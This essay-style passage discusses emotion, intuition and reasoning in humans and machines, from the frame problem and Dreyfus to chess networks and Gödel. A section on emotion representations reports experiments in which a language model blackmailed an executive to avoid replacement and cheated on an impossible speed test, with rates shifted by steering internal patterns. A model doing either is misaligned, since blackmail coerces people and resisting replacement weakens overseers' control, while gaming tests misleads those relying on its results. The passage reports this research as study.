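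The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information but never concludes that moving the wagon will move the bomb.

The designers build R1D1 to work out the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting a proof about how many times the wagon's wheels will turn, having just deduced that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

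The designers then teach R2D1 to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant and adding each one to a list, and the bomb goes off again.

Dennett calls this the frame problem, a name that AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined for a narrower technical puzzle. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can respond to what is relevant in a given context. R2D1 fails because it has to examine a fact before it can dismiss it. A person making a midnight snack knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that opening the fridge won't cause a nuclear disaster, yet never stops to consider either. Dennett offered no solution and thought this was a problem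 for everyone, not only for AI researchers, because people must solve it somehow.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions help people work out which facts are relevant. On his view, an emotion makes some things stand out, and so limits which facts a person considers and which inferences she draws. A woman who is frightened because she smells gas in her kitchen thinks about the stove, the windows and her children, and ignores the colour of the walls without having to decide to.

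One difficulty is that fear must be directed at the right thing. To fear the bomb on the wagon, R1 would already have to treat the bomb as relevant to its plan, which it failed to do. Damasio's learned links partly solve this, since a person hurt in one situation will feel alarm in similar ones. But something must still determine which situations count as similar.

Emotion can also narrow attention to the wrong things. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

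### Feeling or a learned estimate of value

A program could play the Iowa game using only a running average of each deck's results. It would usually draw from the deck with the highest average and occasionally draw at random to keep testing the others. One bad deck pays $100 on each of its first nine cards, so its average is $100, which no $50 deck can match. The tenth card also pays $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, which lowers the average to (900 + 100 − 1,250) / 10 = −$25. The program then moves to a good deck, whose average settles at about $25.

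The same program would play more like a patient if it had a shorter memory. Suppose it judges each deck only by the last card drawn from it. It leaves the bad deck after the $1,250 loss, but the next time it happens to test that deck it wins $100, so it goes back. Bechara and colleagues report that patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. They also cite an analysis by Julie Stout, who found that the latest result influenced the patients' choices more than the whole record did.

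The running average does a marker's job in this game by making one option stand out without a fresh review of every past card, and nobody would think it feels anything. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, similarly describes the damage as affecting value-based learning. Damasio's own theory is partly consistent with this, since it allows the signal to bypass the body and remain unconscious. He accepts that many daily decisions involve no feeling.

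A defender of feeling might say that the game is too easy because the experimenters put everything in dollars. Elliot had to weigh money against his marriage and his reputation, and people may rely on feelings to compare such different things. Damasio suggested that the body combines all the considerations into one overall state, which the brain then reads. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a recent review, strongly criticises the idea that decisions depend on bodily responses in this way. Comparing different things on a common scale doesn't seem to require a body, because Gilg and colleagues found a single measure inside a language model that predicted its choices among very different tasks.

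An estimate of value helps a machine choose between options but doesn't tell it which facts to consider. Language models have largely avoided R2D1's problem without being given a list of what is relevant. Training adjusts the network so that a few earlier words strongly affect the next one and most have little effect. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, agents built on these models worked for hours without stalling over irrelevant facts, though Claude Mythos 5 misjudged the relevance of signs that its targets were real.

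So a machine can decide without a human body, and probably without the kind of markers Damasio described. But these networks learned from human writing, which is full of emotion, and may have acquired something that works like emotion.

### Emotion representations in language models

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measurements of a language model's internal activity can reliably distinguish emotions. In the largest set of experiments, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", without using the word itself (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged that activity for each emotion and subtracted the average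 across all emotions. This left a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they could measure, strengthen or weaken in other situations.

The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The pattern for "terrified" was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was the same.

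Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the patterns affect choices. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low. When the researchers strengthened "blissful" while the model read about an activity, its score rose by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 15%.

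This is the closest thing in a language model to Damasio's markers, because reading about an option activates a pattern that biases the choice. The effects on misbehaviour were even larger. One test was a version of the email scenario in which Claude had blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In another, the model had to write a program that added up lists of numbers fast enough to pass an impossibly strict speed test. It could admit failure or cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the kind of lists in the test.

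| Change to the network | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the speed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was greatly weakened and about 70% of the time when it was greatly strengthened. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

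A sceptic could say that the change only made the model play a desperate character, who then acted desperately. Some of the blackmail transcripts are frantic, which fits this explanation. The programming transcripts fit it less well, because strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often without any visible emotion in what it wrote. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so not every change to the network's activity causes it.

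Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns do not imply any experience. They also work differently from human emotions. The network uses the same patterns for the user, characters in stories and itself as the assistant. The patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting mood behind them, though they could not rule one out.

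The experiments show that emotion patterns influence a language model's decisions, but not that the model needs them to decide. To test this, researchers would have to do something like Elliot's operation. They would remove all the emotion patterns at once, check that the model still passes tests of logic and knowledge, and see whether it can still manage a long project.

When the researchers weakened the pattern for "nervous", the model resorted to blackmail more often and wrote about it confidently, with few of the moral doubts it usually expressed even when it went ahead. This suggests that a machine without feelings may not be harmless. Removing desperation might make it safer, but removing every emotion would also remove its nervousness.

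## Intuition as trained recognition and skill

The claim that machines have no intuition is easiest to test if "intuition" means trained recognition, the kind an experienced nurse or chess player has. Starting in 1965, Hubert Dreyfus argued that the machines of his day lacked this kind of intuition and that writing more rules for them would not help.

### Dreyfus's case against rules

AI researchers in the 1960s hoped to build intelligence out of facts and rules for using them. Marvin Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, would make it very intelligent. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, replied with an argument he took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein:

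1. To follow a rule, you have to recognise that it applies to the situation you are in.
2. If all intelligent behaviour follows rules, you need a further rule to recognise the situation.
3. You need another rule to apply that one, and so on without end.
4. People do manage to act, so at some point they apply a rule without using another rule to do it.

A programmer could accept all this and reply that in a computer the regress stops at data that need no interpretation, such as a hole in a punched card. Dreyfus answered that the human world isn't made up of such data. To recognise a chair, you have to know how it relates to tables, tired people and the shape of the human body, and each of these is as hard to spell out as the chair. This answer is weaker than the regress argument. A camera supplies data that need no interpretation, the brightness of each point in a picture, and Dreyfus had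 no proof that a machine could not get from those data to "chair", though he had better evidence that nobody could write down the steps.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, an updated edition of the book, discusses Cyc, a ten-year project that was still trying to write down common sense, including facts such as that the President's left foot is in Washington when he is. The more facts such a program stores, the longer it takes to find the relevant ones, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find them more easily. Dreyfus concluded that common sense is mostly know-how. In some societies, for example, it is an insult to return a gift at once with an identical one. People who grew up there give the right thing at the right time without consulting a rule, and can also see when a new kind of gift is right.

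In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that recognition needs a body too. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, for a moment you taste neither water nor milk. You were expecting water, and Dreyfus thought such expectations belong to a body that is used to handling things and already knows what a meal is like. He doubted that a computer following strict rules could use a vague expectation of the whole to make sense of the parts. Speech was one of his examples, because listeners hear the same sound differently depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. Machines of the time could distinguish only 20 to 100 sound patterns. Phones now take dictation, so this kind of recognition doesn't need a body, but engineers did not achieve it by writing rules for speech.

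### From novice to expert

Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave an account of how people get beyond rules. The brothers set it out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report funded by the US Air Force. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates it with people learning to drive.

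| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | On a bend, chooses to concentrate on speed, works out whether it is too high, and decides what to do |
| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Feels it and brakes by the right amount without deciding to |

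Hubert Dreyfus rejected the idea that experts still follow the novice's rules, only faster and unconsciously. He compared it to assuming that an adult cyclist must be using invisible training wheels because she needed real ones as a child.

Stuart Dreyfus thinks nobody gets past competence without caring about the results. Competent learners have to choose what to concentrate on, so they feel responsible when things go wrong. He cites Patricia Benner's studies of student nurses, in which those who stayed detached stopped improving. That may be true of nurses, but a program can learn from its mistakes without feeling remorse.

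Gobet and Chassy find little evidence in *Expertise and Intuition* that learners go through distinct stages, since a person can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The number of stages in the Dreyfus brothers' model has also varied, and Rousse and Dreyfus describe six in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*.

The Dreyfus brothers also ran an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers, read out at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own, which suggested that he didn't need to analyse the positions. Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers reported too few details to judge the result, and that a larger, controlled experiment found that a competing task made players choose worse moves. But they agree that fast recognition matters a great deal.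 In one study, players' results at about five seconds a move accounted for 81% of the variation in their ratings at ordinary chess, which allows about three minutes a move.

### Papert's reply

Hubert Dreyfus's most scathing critic was Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus then taught philosophy. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accuses him of the "unthinkable fallacy", concluding that no procedure exists because you can't think of one. Dreyfus had argued that each word in a sentence helps to fix the meaning of the others, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied that by the same reasoning nobody could solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet we can work out both together (x = 100 and y = 1).

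Papert also thought Dreyfus compared machines with people who never miss anything. Dreyfus had pointed out that a horse-betting program might leave out the decisive fact, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, but people at the races miss such facts too.

Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and liked to tell how a ten-year-old had beaten one. Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

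Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine a thousand or a million times larger could do. Size did turn out to matter enormously. But Papert expected intelligence to come from a large body of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. He made fun of "romantic" engineers who hoped it would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, which is roughly what neural networks are when training begins. Papert was right that digital computers could do much more than Dreyfus allowed, but wrong about which approach would succeed.

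### Recognition on the chessboard

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer whom Dreyfus criticized, agreed with Dreyfus that experts often see what to do without working it out. But Simon saw nothing mysterious in this. He wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A chess player who has studied thousands of games remembers many patterns of pieces and the moves that tend to work in them. When she sees one of these patterns again, the move comes to mind.

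The best-known evidence comes from Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*. They showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur (rated "Class A") and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild it from memory on another board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. In others, the researchers had placed the pieces at random.

| Pieces placed correctly after one look | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
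|---|---|---|---|
| Position from a real game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Random position | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The master did no better than the other players on the random boards, which suggests that his advantage on real positions didn't come from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he remembered groups of pieces, which they called chunks. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but five chunks of four or five pieces each make up most of a position. The players' pauses seemed to fit this idea, since they tended to place several related pieces quickly, then stop for more than two seconds before starting on the next group.

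The experiment had only three players, and later work corrected one of its conclusions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The advantage was small, with an extra 400 Elo points corresponding to about one more piece recalled on a random board, compared with about five on a board from a real game. The theory of chunks can explain this, because someone who knows more patterns will find more of them by chance in a random position. Learning these patterns starts with little experience. A study described in PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* found that even beginners remember real positions better than nonsensical ones.

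Dreyfus and Simon still disagreed about what the expert recognises. Dreyfus thought it was the whole position, and that nobody could break it down into parts. He and his brother objected that a position contains several of Simon's chunks, each suggesting a move, and that Simon had not explained how a player chooses between them. That criticism is fair, but experts' small advantage in remembering random boards favours Simon. A random board has no meaning as a whole, so recognising wholes should not help anyone remember it.

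### When to trust an intuition

People can recognise a situation quickly and confidently but still be wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein found that they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for signs to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn what those signs mean.

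Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions. An infection produces signs, and the nurse soon learns whether the baby was infected. Some nurses detect infections before blood tests do. A professional share picker gets plenty of practice, but public information is of so little use in predicting which shares will do well that there is hardly anything to learn. He may feel just as sure as the nurse, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

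Neither condition is about having a body or feelings. If Kahneman and Klein are right, a machine that can learn from examples might acquire good intuitions wherever people can.

### How a network learns to recognise

A single unit of a neural network can illustrate how this happens. Suppose it has to estimate the chance that a baby has an infection from three possible signs: grey skin, a fast pulse and poor feeding. Each sign has a weight, and all the weights start at 0. The unit adds the weights of the signs that are present to get a score *s*, and its estimate is

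p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

When the test result arrives, the training procedure subtracts the estimate from the right answer (1 for infected, 0 for healthy) and adds the difference to the weight of every sign that was present.

| Signs present | Infected? | Estimate | Grey skin | Fast pulse | Poor feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey skin, fast pulse | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fast pulse, poor feeding | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.62 |
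| Grey skin, poor feeding | Yes | 0.47 | 1.03 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The last three columns give the weights after each correction. If a fourth baby has grey skin and no other sign, the unit's estimate is 0.74, even though it was not trained on that combination or given the rule that grey skin is a bad sign.

The example also shows why both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions matter. If the signs had nothing to do with infection, the corrections would raise and lower the weights without improving the estimates. If nobody recorded which babies were infected, there would be no corrections.

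Instead of a list of signs, a real network might receive only the brightness of each point in a photograph, and pass these numbers through many layers of units. The training procedure works out how much each weight contributed to the error and corrects them all. Units in the early layers often come to respond to simple things such as edges, while later ones respond to larger patterns. Nobody has to define a chair by its legs and seat, which the people writing rules could not do successfully.

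### Go and chess

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves. Dreyfus had said that such programs could not reach expert level without intuition, and Gobet and Chassy point out that Deep Blue proved him wrong.

Go is harder to search than chess because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Silver, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their solution in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They trained a network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict the player's next move. It was right 57% of the time, while the best earlier programs were right 44% of the time. The researchers then improved the network by having it play against versions of itself. Without any search,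 it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before every move.

The complete program, AlphaGo, used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and searched only the lines that looked promising. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its method is close to Simon's picture of a human expert, who recognises a few good moves and then checks them.

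Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, built a chess program that doesn't check its moves by searching ahead. They took 10 million online games and had Stockfish, a very strong chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They used the resulting 15 billion or so examples to train a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and chooses the move with the highest value.

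The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength, and it solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. Against other programs, its rating was only about 2300. It had learned from a program that searches, but it did no search of its own during play and relied only on what it had learned.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers matched the strength of earlier chess networks that play without search, using about a thirtieth of the computation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In positions with one clearly best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy, and interfering with this information made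 it choose worse moves. The network seems to have learned a little look-ahead, so what looks like pure recognition from outside may include something like reasoning. The strongest chess programs still combine a network with search.

### Prediction before reasoning

Language models also acquired fast recognition first. Pretraining taught early models such as GPT-3, released in 2020, to produce a plausible next word immediately. They wrote fluently but often failed at multi-step problems, because they tended to answer without working through the steps.

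Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that when a prompt included a few examples with the steps written out, the model began writing out steps too. This raised the share of a set of school arithmetic problems that Google's largest language model at the time could solve from 18% to 57%.

Developers then trained models to write out their reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it rewarded a pretrained model mainly for correct answers to problems. The model learned to write longer and longer chains of reasoning, and its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

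Language models had something like intuition before they could reason reliably, and they still write each step of their reasoning by predicting what comes next. This order is the reverse of what we would expect if machines were pure reasoners, and also of the Dreyfus brothers' five stages, in which people begin with explicit rules and end with fluent recognition.

If intuition means trained recognition, the premise that a machine has only reason is therefore false. Simon's definition requires only that a familiar pattern brings back what someone has learned about it, so a model that feels nothing can still have hunches. Whether machines lack direct insight into truth, as the Vatican note holds, is a separate question.

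### What is left of Dreyfus's case

Dreyfus was right that rules were not enough. Nobody managed to write common sense down as rules, and the systems that now take dictation, describe photographs and hold conversations learned to do so from examples. The arithmetic inside a neural network also follows exact rules, but none of them defines a chair or specifies when a gift is an insult. In the 1970s, Dreyfus had already accepted that people might one day build an intelligent machine from the right components.

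In 1992 Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as an alternative to rules, but he thought, wrongly, that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". A network has to apply what it has learned to new cases as people would, and he doubted that it could do this without human concerns and something like a human body. One of his examples came from the Cyc project: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Dreyfus thought we know that Mary wanted the dog, not the window, partly by imagining how we would feel in her place. Chatbots can now easily tell what "it" refers to in such sentences.

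Chatbots get this skill from text written by people with bodies, as a defender of Dreyfus could point out, but people also learn a great deal from what others tell them. Dreyfus discusses the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was blind from birth, couldn't use her hands to read braille, and acquired much of her common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, a body that moved around in the world, and long experience of dealing with people. A language model has far less of all this and can still make sense of Mary and the dog, so a body can't be necessary for this part of common sense. It may be necessary for other skills, such as knowing how hard to grip an egg, and may still matter for understanding the physical world.

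Unfamiliar cases are a more serious problem for the machines. Dreyfus illustrates this with a story that Gwern later investigated and concluded probably never happened. In the story, an army network learned to pick out photographs of tanks hidden in a forest, but it was recognising the weather, because all the tank photographs came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one. Similar failures have occurred. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and they had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

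Even a superhuman player can have this weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit mistakes by KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games, although it played Go badly by normal standards. One of its methods was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. Human players learned to do the same. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences and found that newly trained attackers could defeat all of them.

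Human recognition also fails in unfamiliar situations, as it did when Chase and Simon's master looked at random boards. But he could tell that something was wrong, and he even complained that some of the real positions looked "unreasonable". A person who notices this can slow down and think. KataGo kept playing as if it were winning, although Kahneman and Klein's share-picker would probably have carried on too.

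## Intuition as direct insight into truth

The Vatican note denies that machines have *intellectus*, the direct insight by which people see, for instance, that a whole is greater than its part. A Catholic critic of AI could agree and still accept that machines recognise chess positions, spoken words and signs of infection. One reason to believe that people have *intellectus* is that reasoning seems unable to start without it.

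### Where proofs have to stop

Aristotle argued in the *Posterior Analytics*, in the fourth century BC, that we know the first principles of a subject without proof. A proof needs premises, and if you can know those premises only by proving them, you need further premises. The proofs then go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop at something you haven't proved. Nobody can complete an endless series of proofs, and a circular proof shows only that a statement is true if it is true. Aristotle called the state of mind in which we know first principles *nous*, which medieval translators rendered as *intellectus*.

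Aristotle's account of how people reach first principles begins with ordinary perception. Animals perceive things, and some of them remember what they perceive. From many memories of the same thing people gain experience, and from experience they grasp a general principle. Aristotle compares this to a fleeing army that recovers when one soldier makes a stand, then another, until the line has re-formed. Forming a general principle from many remembered cases is not very different from training an AI model. His argument establishes that every proof starts from something unproved, but it does not establish that only a special kind of direct insight can supply that starting point.

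### The Tortoise and Achilles

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, argued that even agreed premises are not enough. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple proof:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

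The conversation then goes wrong in three steps.

1. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, because he has not yet accepted that Z follows. Achilles asks him to accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down as another premise.
2. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C but still not Z, because he has not accepted that Z follows from those three. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
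3. The Tortoise accepts D as well, and asks for E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

At the end of Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the narrator comes back after some months and finds Achilles still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

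Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* concludes that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. Writing the rule down as another premise doesn't help, because the Tortoise can accept any number of premises and still infer nothing. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who thought that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Reasoning therefore depends on something other than further reasoned steps. Hume similarly argued that no number of beliefs will move someone to act if they have no desires.

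### Insight or a habit of inferring

Seeing that Z follows, which a defender of insight will say the Tortoise fails to do, would not end the regress. If he suddenly saw that Z must be true if A and B are, the belief he gained would be C, which he had already accepted without getting any closer to Z. The regress ends only when he moves from A and B to Z. For that he needs a disposition to infer, which he could have with or without an experience of seeing.

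Computers have such dispositions. Mathematicians use a programming language called Lean to write formal proofs. Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, generally by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If a Lean file contains a proof of P and a proof of "if P then Q", the checker accepts Q. Nobody has to add a line stating that this step is valid, so the Tortoise's question doesn't come up.

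But good reasoning requires more than a disposition to infer. An engineer could build a checker that infers "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", and it would run just as smoothly. Perhaps people can see that this rule is bad and Lean's is good, while a machine has whichever rule its builders gave it. This is a better argument for insight because it concerns what makes an inference right.

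But people can also discover that the rule is bad by finding a street that is wet from a burst pipe, and training could correct a machine the same way. Such tests cannot guarantee that a good rule will never fail, since we have to use rules of inference to interpret the results. Insight has a mixed record, so it does not supply that guarantee either. For example, the principle that a whole is greater than its part fails for infinite collections on the usual measure of their size. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet we can pair every whole number with an even one (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on) and leave none out on either side.

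### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939, Turing described more exactly what intuition does in mathematics. He divided mathematical reasoning between two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning", which are often but not always correct. Ingenuity helps intuition by arranging statements and diagrams so that nobody could seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain.

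For example, 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, and no other set of prime numbers multiplies to 60. Someone might find it obvious that every whole number above 1 has only one such breakdown. The proof still relies on some intuition, but it replaces this one large judgement with many small ones that are less open to criticism.

A formal logic allows only steps from a fixed list of rules. Intuition is then necessary for choosing the axioms and rules, but not for checking a proof. Ingenuity is also unnecessary in principle, because a machine could produce every possible proof in turn until it found the right one. Turing wrote that "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Before 1931, some mathematicians hoped to find one finite list of axioms and rules that would settle every mathematical question, after which nobody would need intuition again.

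Kurt Gödel ended that hope. His theorem applies to any system of axioms and rules that a machine could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a claim about what the system can prove becomes a claim about numbers.
2. He used the code to build a statement G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G.
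3. If the system contained a proof of G, G would be false. The rules would also allow a proof of the opposite of G, so the system would be inconsistent.
4. So if the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

He also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Adding G as a new axiom produces a stronger system, but that system has an unprovable truth of its own. Turing studied what happens when we repeat this step. We extend a logic L to L1, then L2 and so on, then combine all of these into one logic, which we can extend again. He hoped intuition would be needed only to recognise that a formula correctly describes a stage in this sequence.

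Turing proved that if every whole number has some property, and a machine could check that property for each number, then the statement that they all have it becomes provable shortly after the first infinite stage. But his proof relies on a description of that stage that is correct only if the statement is true, so recognising that the description is correct is as hard as recognising that the statement is true. Welch's *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* describes the thesis's results as equivocal, and Valor Yébenes's *Alan Turing and the origin of artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the thesis a failed attempt to eliminate intuition.

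Turing's definition covers trained recognition as well as insight, because it describes how judgements arrive, not what produces them. A machine that guesses well could therefore have intuition in his sense. Gödel's theorem rules out replacing every such judgement with one fixed, error-free set of rules.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that the theorem proves more than this, namely that no machine can equal a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. In outline:

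1. Suppose some machine could prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so some formal system F proves exactly those statements.
3. F is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own statement G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she can prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

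The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given the main reply in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to contain everything she can prove, so she would have to know that her own mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction. She can't prove this, because F would contain her proof, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

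She might say that she simply sees that her reasoning is consistent, but mathematicians have been wrong about this. It once seemed natural that any description, such as "is a prime number", picks out the set of things that fit it, and the logician Gottlob Frege built a system on a similar principle. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that this led to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't.

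Lucas answered that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including 0 = 1, whereas people who find a contradiction go back and give something up. But a program can also retract an earlier conclusion when it finds a contradiction. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had already objected to treating the theorem as a limit on machines that are allowed to make mistakes. Today's language models make mistakes even though they compute by exact rules. The mathematical statements they produce are not all consistent with one another, so the third premise is false of them.

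Even if F exists and is consistent, a system that captured everything one person could prove might be too complicated for her to recognise, so she could be a machine, in the relevant sense, without knowing which one.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human mind could solve. He favoured the first option but did not think his incompleteness theorem proved it. Neither option determines how good a machine could become at the problems mathematicians actually work on.

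### The proofs of 2026

AI became extremely good at those problems in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results in areas from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography, all found by an unreleased model. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation at the company's customer rates. People then used the model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model later translated each argument into Lean.

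In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more papers. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. A week after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Feige had already noted in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that AI was increasingly producing, almost entirely by itself, work as good as papers at major theoretical computer science conferences.

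Exhaustive search alone could not have produced these results. If every step of a proof offered only ten choices, there would be 10^100 possible proofs of a hundred steps, too many for any computer to work through. A model has to guess which ideas to try, as a Go program has to guess which moves to examine. In the August work, the formal check came after the model had found the argument, just as human mathematicians normally use Lean to check arguments they have already found.

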